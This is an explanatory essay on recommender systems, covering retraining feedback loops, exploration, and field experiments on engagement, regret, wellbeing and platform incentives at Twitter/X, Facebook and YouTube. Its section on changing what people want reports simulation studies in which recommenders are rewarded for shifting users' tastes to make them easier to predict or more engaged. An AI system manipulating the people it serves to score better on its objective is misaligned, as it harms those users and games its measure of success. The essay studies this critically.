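Weighting can't correct for an item that is never shown, because the item has no clicks to weight. This matters more when a platform keeps retraining its model on the results of its own recommendations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated that loop with 100 users, who each consumed one item per round, and ten new items were added every round. To choose, a user multiplied how much she expected to like each item by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is the item's place in the list, and took the item with the highest result. She therefore had to expect to like the second item about 1.74 times as much as the first to choose it instead.

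For the first ten rounds, the system showed the newest items in random order. Suppose that by then six users have chosen item A and five have chosen item B, though people like the two equally. In round 11, a recommender that ranks by popularity puts A first and B second. Most users who haven't yet chosen either pick A, and few like B enough to choose it despite its lower place. By the time the system retrains in round 12, A's lead has grown from one user to twenty or thirty. The new data seem to confirm that A is better, although the ranking produced most of the difference. The simulation repeated this cycle for 90 rounds.

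To measure the effect, Chaney and her co-authors paired each user with the one the system considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had consumed by the number that either had. Two users with 20 items each and five in common would score 5/35, or 14%. People with the same tastes should end up with some of the same items, so they compared each pair's score with the one it would have had under ideal recommendations, based on each user's true tastes.

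When the simulated system trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, then drifted back to the ideal level. When it retrained in every round, all four realistic recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the gap grew over time without a matching gain in benefit. The users who benefited least, compared with ideal recommendations, had generally become the most like their neighbours. People with unusual tastes may be the ones who lose, though this is a correlation within the simulation.

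Chaney and colleagues' results depend on the assumptions that users have fixed tastes, never leave and always consume something. Their simulation shows that retraining alone can make people's behaviour too similar, even if nobody's preferences change. It can't show how large the effect is on a real platform that corrects for position and tries out new items. In a preliminary test within the simulation, weighting raised benefit and reduced similarity.

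Under other assumptions, the feedback loop does not necessarily narrow what each person sees. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and Ferragina (2025) simulated retraining with Amazon shopping data. Individual shoppers bought a wider variety of things, while overall demand concentrated on a few popular items. Shoppers became more alike only under some of the recommenders.

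### Showing things the model is unsure about

A video that 5% of viewers would click has a 36% chance of getting no clicks in its first 20 showings. If the system then stops showing it, it collects no more data that could correct the mistake. Exploration means deliberately showing some items that have uncertain predictions or would otherwise rank low, to find out how people respond.

Showing random items usually reduces engagement at first. If the usual recommendations get clicks 4% of the time and random ones 1%, giving one place in every hundred to a random item loses 0.75% of all clicks. That is a lot for a large platform, where successful changes often gain much less. Engineers can reduce this loss by testing only plausible candidates, but then they learn nothing about the rest.

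The benefit of exploration is hard to measure with an ordinary A/B test. If exploration in one group uncovers a good new video, the system soon recommends it to the other group too, and the difference between them disappears. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) avoids this by splitting the videos as well as the users between the groups. In live experiments on a large short-video platform, exploration increased the range of videos the system could usefully recommend, which improved long-term engagement.

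Random variation also helps separate the effect of a recommendation from the taste of the person who receives it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* describes a five-week experiment in which Netflix divided members into eight groups of about a million each. In each group, it randomly replaced some recommendations with titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows. The changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests, so members probably noticed nothing unusual.

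One platform seems to have explored by accident. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a major short-video app's campaign to get people to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest, but only for a random group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

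Luo and his co-authors favour the explanation that the app had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. Those users rarely saw any, so the system collected little data that could change its estimate of their tastes. The campaign supplied the missing responses, and the retrained system kept recommending similar videos after the reminders stopped. Another possible explanation is that people acquired a taste for celebrity videos during the week, which would produce much the same log data. The researchers argue against this partly by pointing to how the effect differed between users who had previously seen more of this content and those who had seen less.

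They describe the result as a better match between content and users. It failed by the campaign's own standard, and extra viewing at three in the morning is poor evidence that anyone was better off.

### Users who manage their own feeds

What the system shows distorts its data, and users can add to the distortion by steering their future recommendations, like the listener who refused a singer she liked in order to get calm music. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this. They recruited 750 people to use a custom-built music player for two five-minute sessions each, and analysed data from 657 of them.

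All participants heard random songs, and only their instructions differed. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing.

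People who thought that likes mattered most liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought that listening time mattered most. Expecting personal recommendations led people to give 3.6 more ratings, make 3.0 more quick skips and spend less time on each song. They seem to have hurried through the music to give the algorithm more data, enjoying it somewhat less as a result.

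Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. This could plausibly explain why people who heard that likes mattered used the like button. It is less convincing for those who heard only about listening time, because they gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than people who heard nothing, even though nobody had mentioned likes to them.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% described doing something similar on real services. The figure is rough because Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and its results varied widely between runs. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others browsed privately or kept several YouTube accounts so that a friend's link wouldn't affect their recommendations. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* cites research on TikTok users who followed and shared certain accounts partly to change what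 other people saw, because they believed the app was suppressing marginalised groups.

The experiment can't show how much of this happens on real platforms, which rarely tell users which signals the algorithm uses. But this behaviour can make A/B tests harder to interpret. If a new ranking leads to more likes, people may prefer it, or they may be working harder to correct it.

### Changing what people want

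Recommendations may also change people's tastes. All media do this to some extent, and much of the change is welcome, as when someone discovers jazz. The concern with recommenders is that they may score better by changing people in ways they wouldn't choose.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) start with a system that engineers judge by how well it predicts clicks. If a reader is equally likely to click on politics or sport, even the best guess about her next click is right only half the time. If repeatedly showing her politics makes her choose it nine times out of ten, guessing politics will be right 90% of the time, though the model is no better. Accuracy would also rise if the system drove her away and more predictable readers took her place.

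Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for making its readers easier to predict, because it only corrects the error on the current click. Krueger and his co-authors built a simple simulated news site to see what might change that. Showing readers a topic always increased their interest in it, and readers became less likely to return if the top story didn't interest them. The researchers then added an outer layer of training that ran 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with altered copies of the most accurate. Readers' interests now shifted faster and further. The measure of success hadn't changed, but the outer layer favoured recommenders whose earlier choices had made their readers easier to predict.

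A system has a more direct incentive to change users' tastes when it aims at engagement over a long period. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that they expect the system to serve well. Some tastes also made users' choices less random, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. One system maximised engagement at each step, and another maximised total engagement over the whole period. A third also aimed at the total, but was rewarded for choices that suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

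| Total engagement value, judged by | Each step | Long run | Long run, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system scored highest on the usual measure but lowest when judged by its users' original tastes. Even the step-by-step system shifted those tastes somewhat, though it wasn't rewarded for doing so. The adjustment largely prevented the shift but reduced the long-run system's engagement by about 30%. Original tastes are an imperfect standard, because a system that held everyone to them would never introduce anyone to a new genre such as jazz.

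Both results come from simulations designed so that tastes could shift. Krueger and his co-authors say the shift is built into their simulation, and Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a system optimising for the long run would act on the incentive to shift tastes. Carroll's team wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how far harmful shifts occur in practice. YouTube's ranker is designed to improve longer-term outcomes, so the conditions for the incentive exist, but this is not evidence that it changes users' tastes.

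There is less field evidence, and it is less alarming. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* reports an experiment on YouTube by Liu, Baum and colleagues, including Chaney and Stewart, who warned about the retraining loop. The limited effects on political polarisation are somewhat reassuring, but people's tastes in entertainment could shift without their politics changing. The sleep campaign showed a lasting change in behaviour on a real platform, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the algorithm learning about tastes that people already had. Neither experiment shows a live system raising engagement by changing what people want.

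Ratings depend on exposure too, so a recommender that influences what people watch also influences which ratings it gets next. Entries to the Netflix Prize could not have this effect, because customers had given every rating before the first team entered. A live system trained on ratings would face the same retraining loop as one trained on clicks. By the same reasoning that Krueger et al. apply to clicks, it could even reduce its RMSE by making people's opinions more uniform.

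RMSE and engagement targets reward different changes in users. A user who comes to love everything improves RMSE no more than one who comes to dislike everything, provided the system predicts both correctly. An engagement score improves whenever a user watches more, whether the system found her something better or made her harder to satisfy with anything else.

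## What do experiments find when engagement is compared with users' own judgements?

Most of the evidence so far that engagement can diverge from benefit comes from models and simulations, but researchers have also tested the idea on real users. They have either asked users about posts a platform picked or changed what users saw and surveyed them afterwards. Some of these studies measure preference in the moment, meaning whether someone wants a post as she reads it. Others measure regret, meaning whether she would rather spend the time differently, judged in hindsight or in advance. Others measure wellbeing, meaning how happy, anxious or satisfied with life she has been over several weeks. She may enjoy every clip she watches in bed, wish the next morning that she had gone to sleep, and be no less happy over the month. Evidence that engagement diverges from one of these measures therefore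 doesn't establish that it diverges from the others.

The results are mostly given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If two sets of answers follow bell curves whose averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart, a random answer from the higher set is higher than one from the lower set about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. At 0.5 standard deviations, the figure is 64%.

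### Twitter's ranked feed and the latest posts

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's ranking with 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed while hiding the page. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order. For each post, they said how the author seemed to feel, how it made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

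The chronological list accounts for people's own choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows only angry columnists will see anger in both lists, so the difference between the lists is better evidence about the ranking than the ranked feed alone. The table gives that difference in standard deviations, with a plus sign where the ranked feed scored higher.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
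|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political posts in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

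The bottom row compares engagement with users' judgement most directly, and the results are mixed. Overall, people slightly preferred the posts ranked for them to a chronological list of posts from accounts they followed. They liked the political posts the ranking selected less than the latest political posts from those accounts, so it probably did somewhat better than the chronological list on non-political posts. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. Those tests covered the whole feed, so they don't show how long people spent on the political posts they said they didn't want.

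Milli and her co-authors expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less upset, because Twitter tested its ranking partly on whether people came back. Readers reported 0.12 standard deviations more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The ranking seems to have favoured posts that stirred any strong feeling, but anger much more than the others.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a national election survey. They also had to judge every post, whereas in ordinary use they could have scrolled past the ones that annoyed them. The findings held when the researchers used only the first five posts, and when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the post authors' emotions and hostility. The chronological list is an imperfect baseline, though, because people often follow accounts that the ranking first showed them.

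### Ranking the same posts by stated preference

Milli and her co-authors then built a third feed from the same answers. Each of the roughly 20 posts a person had judged scored 1 if they wanted to see posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring posts made up the new feed. This feed was bound to please people more, since their own answers had selected it, so the other changes it produced are more informative.

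Posts in the new feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than posts in the engagement feed, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The new feed was also less partisan and less hostile. Almost all of this reduction came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Readers' feelings about either political group afterwards did not differ significantly between the two feeds. If a user rejects every post from the other party, including civil ones, a system that follows her choices will make her feed calmer and more one-sided.

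The researchers reduced this side effect by changing how they broke ties, which were common because posts could receive only three possible scores. The first version broke ties at random. When the researchers instead chose the less hostile posts first, attacks fell sharply and people did not see more posts from their own side. Both versions had to choose from about 20 posts, roughly half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked. A platform could search thousands of posts and might find civil ones from opponents that people would welcome.

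In an earlier study, *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Amanda Agan, Diag Davenport, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan argue that a system trained on quick, unreflective actions will copy the biases behind them. According to Milli and her co-authors, that study found that ranking Facebook posts by engagement showed people more from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed them less. On Twitter, with groups defined by party, ranking by stated preference instead showed people more from their own group.

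Milli and her co-authors suggest that people may favour their own race or religion only on impulse, but their own party on reflection too. That seems plausible, since many people would be embarrassed to say they wanted fewer posts from people of another race but comfortable saying it about another party. Embarrassment could also change what people say without changing what they want, which would make the survey answers on race and religion less reliable. Either way, replacing impulsive data with deliberate data removes only the biases that people disown when asked.

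### Posts that clash with people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, asked people about their general values instead of their opinion of each post. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users whose mix of ethnicity, gender and partisanship matched the country's. Participants completed a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from their ranked "For You" feeds and their "Following" feeds, and the researchers scored the values each post expressed.

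Posts from the accounts people followed generally matched their values, but X's ranking tended to amplify the ones that matched less well. What people said they valued therefore correlated negatively with what the algorithm promoted. According to the researchers' own account, reposted by Fast Company Middle East as *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, X was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. It was most likely to demote posts about looking after people, being dependable, protecting nature and concern for people far away. The amplified posts were more than four times as misaligned with Democrats' values as with Republicans', but that ratio doesn't show how large the mismatch was for either party.

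The researchers think replies are the most likely explanation. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they often replied to things that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But at the revised weights Twitter used in 2023, that share would have supplied about two-thirds of the points if all the other interactions had been likes. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the study as finding that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the researchers' explanation is specifically about replies. If they are right, a platform can reduce the weight of replies and keep learning from other actions.

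The study observed feeds without changing them, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. Its data come from the last weeks of a presidential campaign, and X has since changed how it treats replies. A post can also clash with a user's values without being unwanted. Someone who cares about nature may want to read about a plan to drill in a wildlife reserve because she opposes it, and may be glad she argued with its author. The Twitter audit gives stronger evidence here because it surveyed people about the posts themselves, and it found a gap for political posts too.

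People can apparently reshape their feeds to reflect their values when they have controls for doing so. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested controls that let users set how much each value should count, in experiments with 141 and 250 people. The resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-ranked feeds. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds made only of agreeable values would be "a very scary and dark reality", though he thought many people would deliberately ask for some variety.

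### Paying people to use their phones less

Someone can want each post as she sees it and still wish she had stopped an hour earlier, so studying regret requires a different kind of experiment. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and analysed data from 1,933 of them. Participants installed an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their combined use averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

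The researchers define addiction as habit combined with a lack of self-control. Habit means using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, while a lack of self-control means she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance. They designed a separate test for each.

To test for habit, they paid a random group 2.50 dollars for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. Those minutes were evidently worth less than 2.50 dollars an hour to the people who gave them up, although they look like any other minutes in a log. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that, which suggests that habit played a part, since use should otherwise have returned to normal immediately.

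To test self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. People who already use their phones exactly as they planned have no reason to want such limits. Yet 89% of the group set limits tight enough to affect them, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

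The often-quoted result, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, comes from combining the two tests in an economic model. The model treats the 22 minutes as the direct effect of removing the problem and adds the effect of weaker habits. A simplified version of the calculation shows why the habit part is so large. The 56-minute reduction was followed by reductions of 19 and then 12 minutes. If each later effect is 12/19 of the one before, then every minute cut in one period leads, in total, to a reduction of

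$$1 + \frac{19/56}{1 - 12/19} \approx 1.92 \text{ minutes}$$

A limit that directly removes 22 minutes a day in every period would therefore eventually remove about 42. The full model's estimate is 48 minutes, or 31% of the original 153.

The experiment measured a 16% fall in use, and the rest of the estimate comes from the model. If habits worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and his colleagues think this may reflect some loss of motivation. The model's estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that the limits removed the whole self-control problem. People often postponed their limits. Following them strictly would have cut use by 53 minutes a day.

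People with limits spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps, which offset some of the reduction. The surveys also guided participants through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, and merely offering the feature would probably have had a smaller effect. The participants were volunteers studied early in the pandemic, though giving more weight to under-represented groups made the estimated problem larger.

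The experiment tested whole apps without changing their ranking, so it can't show how much of the regretted time was due to algorithms that optimise for engagement. An app that showed posts in chronological order could also be hard to stop using.

### Feeds without the ranking

Experiments that turn the ranking off come closer to isolating its effect. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led a team of academics and Meta researchers that moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. Meta could not veto the findings, according to the team's announcement, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023).

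People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed. Their daily use was 37% above that of the average American user, compared with 73% above for the ranked-feed group. They also engaged less with the posts they saw. Results by other standards were mixed. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43%, from about 3.2% of the feed to 1.8%, but posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from about 2.6% to 4.4%, and political content rose by 15%.

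None of this had a significant effect on people's polarisation, political knowledge or other main political attitudes. Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed reshared posts, which cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by about 31%. People then knew less about the news, but their attitudes did not measurably change. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. It found no measurable change in eight attitudes chosen in advance.

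These results count against the idea that ranking by engagement was quickly making Facebook's users more extreme. They are less informative about whether ranking served those users well. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that people liked the content of the chronological feed less, so use may have fallen partly because the feed was a worse product. It also objects to the baseline, because a chronological feed can include everything from busy pages and groups, and one made only of friends' original posts would probably perform very differently. Political attitudes also change slowly, so three months may be too short to move them.

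A newer experiment on X tested the effects of switching users to the ranked feed as well as away from it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) followed 4,965 American users for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it.

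Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of them used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change.

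For the much larger group who had started on the ranked feed, turning it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. Their engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. Gauthier and his co-authors explain the difference between the groups partly by which accounts people followed. The ranked feed led people new to it to follow conservative activists, and a person who follows an account keeps seeing its posts after the ranking stops. If the same thing happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiment could have found no effect even though years of ranking had already influenced people. This explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

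The experiment is good evidence that X's ranking influenced people's political views, but weak evidence that it harmed them by their own standards. A change in views doesn't show what people prefer, whether they have regrets or whether their wellbeing fell. Someone who changes her mind about immigration after reading new accounts may be glad she found them.

The popularity of ranked feeds also does not prove that users prefer them. Three-quarters of the participants used X's ranked feed, but it was the default, and many may never have considered the alternative. The best evidence that some people do prefer it is that newcomers kept using it and that the Twitter audit found a small overall preference for it.

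### Effects on wellbeing

The X experiment found no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction. Larger changes have produced small improvements. In the phone experiment, people paid to cut down scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of wellbeing, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. For people who had only the limits, the overall index did not change significantly either.

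Leaving a platform altogether has effects of a similar size. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) compared people who left a platform for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, in which people who left Facebook reported higher wellbeing but knew less about politics.

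Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in a policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, that an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is roughly 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as group training and individual therapy. That is a respectable result for using a phone an hour less, but much smaller than one might expect from public debate about social media.

Better ranking might help users more than the small effects of leaving a platform would suggest, because people who deactivate also lose the parts they find useful. The two-system model suggests comparing the platform with a better version of itself instead. If a person's Facebook feed gives her news of her friends and an hour of arguments with strangers, leaving may hardly change her wellbeing, while a feed with the news but not the arguments might improve it noticeably. The chronological feeds in these experiments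 didn't test this, since they removed the ranking without replacing it with one designed for a better goal.

### How large is the gap, and for what content?

The clearest gap in users' preferences in the moment concerns politics. People wanted the political posts chosen by Twitter's ranking less than they wanted the latest political posts from accounts they followed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Assuming preferences follow a bell curve, people would prefer a random post from the latest ones to a random ranked one about 55% of the time. This is a small but consistent difference in a feed that people see every day. Across all topics, the difference was a third as large, and people preferred the ranked posts.

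The gap is larger for regret, and it depends on the app. In the phone experiment's first survey, 42% of people said they used their phones the right amount, and almost everybody else said too much. The average participant wanted to spend 22% less time on Facebook, the most tempting app in the study. People also wanted to cut down on games, video streaming and messaging. They were content with the time they spent on email, news and maps, and wanted slightly more music and podcasts. The pattern doesn't follow the use of recommendation algorithms very closely. People regretted some of their time on messaging apps, which mostly show messages in the order they arrive, but wanted slightly more time on music services, which recommend heavily.

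The answers are also from 2020, and TikTok was not among the six apps the experiment tracked. Allcott and his co-authors note in their 2026 brief that feeds of short videos have since spread across platforms and may be among the most engaging features of social media. The experiment can't show whether people regret time spent on these feeds more than the time they spent on Facebook in 2020.

People can regret some of the time they spend on a platform and still benefit greatly from it overall. Under simplifying assumptions, the brief estimates that self-control problems cost $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. It also cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to those users, beyond what they pay. On these estimates, most people are right to keep their accounts but would be better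 off using them less.

Individual results vary widely around these averages. The model's estimate of daily use caused by self-control problems is under ten minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Both the payments and the limits were most helpful to the people who had said at the start that they wanted to cut down, and who had scored highest on the survey's measures of addiction.

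## Is the gap a measurement problem or a business choice?

People in the phone experiment spent more time on Facebook than they wanted to. Facebook may have had a measurement problem and been unable to tell the unwanted time from the rest, in which case companies would serve users better if they knew what users wanted. Or its managers may have made a business choice, knowing that people regretted some of their use but accepting it because it brought in revenue.

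Both explanations fit a company that keeps raising time spent, so engagement figures can't be used to tell which is right. The difference shows in what a company does when it learns that a change would help users but reduce use. Suppose a test finds that a calmer ranking raises satisfaction by 2% and lowers time spent by 1%. The company should now adopt the new ranking if measurement was the obstacle, but if revenue was the obstacle, it will drop the idea until a law, a rival or an exodus of users makes it worthwhile. Companies rarely publish these decisions, so documents from lawsuits and leaks are important evidence.

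### How minutes become revenue

For a service paid for by adverts, revenue is roughly

$$\text{users} \times \text{minutes per user} \times \text{adverts per minute} \times \text{price per advert}$$

A hypothetical app has 1,000 users who each spend 30 minutes a day on it. They see one advert every two minutes, and each advert earns one cent, so the app makes 150 dollars a day. If a new ranking keeps them for 33 minutes, the app makes 165 dollars.

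Meta's revenue growth can be broken down the same way. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, reported that the company had shown 14% more adverts than a year earlier at an average price 12% higher. Together, these increases imply growth of about 28%, close to the 27% rise in advertising revenue. That revenue reached 59.4 billion dollars, about 98% of the total. Li attributed the extra adverts to growth in engagement and users, and to adjustments in how many adverts people see. She said the two main drivers of revenue were engaging experiences and Meta's effectiveness at making money from that engagement.

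The link between time spent and revenue is sometimes weak. Extra minutes create more space for adverts, which tends to lower the price of each one. Li said that strong growth in the number of adverts shown, particularly in lower-earning regions and parts of the apps, had held back the average price. Advertisers also want sales, and people scrolling half-asleep late at night may not buy much.

Raising engagement can reduce long-term revenue if it makes more users leave. If 2% of the invented app's users leave each month, the average user stays for 50 months and brings in 4.50 dollars a month, for a total of 225 dollars. Suppose the new ranking raises monthly revenue per user to 4.95 dollars but irritates people, so that 2.5% leave each month. The average user now stays for 40 months and brings in 198 dollars, 12% less than before. Yet for about a year and a half, the app would earn more each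 month from its existing users than it would have under the old ranking, because the extra minutes arrive at once and the departures build up slowly. A one-month A/B test would therefore make the change seem a clear success.

A company in that position is hurting both its users and itself, and a better measure would help both. The business explanation applies most clearly to people who regret some of the time they spend but will not leave over it. Netflix's argument that subscriptions keep viewing time close to value is also weak for these users.

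### Time as a target

In 2012, YouTube set a company-wide target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time, according to *Measure What Matters* (2018), a book on goal-setting by the investor John Doerr. YouTube reached it in October 2016. During those four years, a team whose idea shortened viewing sessions would have had to justify it.

Doerr's chapter on YouTube also describes a decision that went against the watch-time target. YouTube stopped recommending lurid, tabloid-style videos, and three weeks later watch time was down by half a percent. Managers kept the change, and within three months watch time had risen above its earlier level. This is the company's own story, in a book that celebrates its targets, so we can't assume the decision was typical. Still, it is what one would expect if managers wanted to serve viewers and had watch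 time as an imperfect guide. The same is true of YouTube's decisions to accept fewer views when it first switched to watch time and, later, to survey viewers about which minutes they valued.

At Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg himself set goals for how much time users spent. Reuters reported on his testimony at the Los Angeles trial in February 2026 and described emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he aimed to raise that time by double-digit percentages. He told the court that the company used to have such goals but had since changed its approach.

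Whatever its internal goals are now, Meta still cites time spent to investors as a sign of success. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Zuckerberg credited better recommendations with a 5% increase in time spent on Facebook that quarter and a 6% increase on Instagram. A year later Li said that time on Instagram had grown by double digits, largely because of improvements to recommendations. She also announced Meta's largest improvement ever in a single release to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos. It raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%.

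That change is tiny for one user but large for the company. If Instagram supplied half of Meta's advertising revenue, and revenue rose in proportion to sessions, a 0.15% increase would be worth about $45 million a quarter. Executives on an earnings call are addressing shareholders and would naturally choose numbers that bear on revenue, so reporting a gain in sessions doesn't prove that engineers were aiming at sessions.

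Li said the gains were especially strong in reshares and time spent, which she called "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". YouTube had made much the same assumption about watch time in 2012. The material on Reels may be different, but Meta had good reason to know from its data scientists' findings about reshares on Facebook that a reshare can mean several things.

### Decisions that would have cost engagement

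The most direct evidence for the business explanation is still an internal Facebook summary from 2020, in which Zuckerberg opposed extending a ranking change if it would materially reduce "meaningful social interactions". His staff had already identified the problem and a way to address it. Revenue may not have been his only concern, since Facebook had adopted the measure partly in the name of wellbeing, but the case counts against the view that better information would have been enough.

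Neither a measurement problem nor a business choice explains very well why Facebook was slow to stop rewarding angry reactions, since the change did not reduce activity on the platform. Managers' nervousness about ranking one emotion above another probably explains the delay better than greed does.

Even a company that cared equally about satisfaction and engagement would tend to favour engagement, because it can measure engagement far more precisely. Suppose a test has a million users in each group, and 1% of them answer a survey. Each group then provides a million records of time spent but only 10,000 survey answers. Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so if the two measures vary equally from person to person, the survey average is ten times as noisy. A drop in satisfaction would have to be ten times as large as a rise in engagement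 for the company to detect it as reliably. The company could therefore adopt many small changes that each raise engagement detectably but lower satisfaction by too little to detect.

The gap is a real measurement problem, but its size depends partly on how much the company decides to spend on measurement. A larger survey would usually annoy users and bore managers, but a company with billions of users could still survey more of them, so choosing not to can also be a business decision.

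Meta has been collecting more stated preferences. Li described an Instagram page where people can write in ordinary language what they want to see, and a similar Facebook feature. She also said that more detailed records were helping the models learn which kinds of engagement are more or less valuable to users. This supports the measurement explanation, at least as an account of what Meta's engineers are working on. As evidence that the Facebook feature was succeeding, she cited retention of over 80% among users who engaged with it, which shows that people used the controls but not that their feeds improved.

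### What the court cases add

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the 6-million-dollar verdict. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July. It is contesting the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). So's *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube is also challenging the verdict. Appeals in California often take more than a year.

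If that finding survives, it comes close to the business explanation, though it concerns whole products and one plaintiff. Such cases are also about features other than ranking. The features at issue in the states' lawsuit against Meta included infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, likes and appearance-altering filters, according to Fortune (2026). Most of these could lengthen a session under any ranking, including a chronological one.

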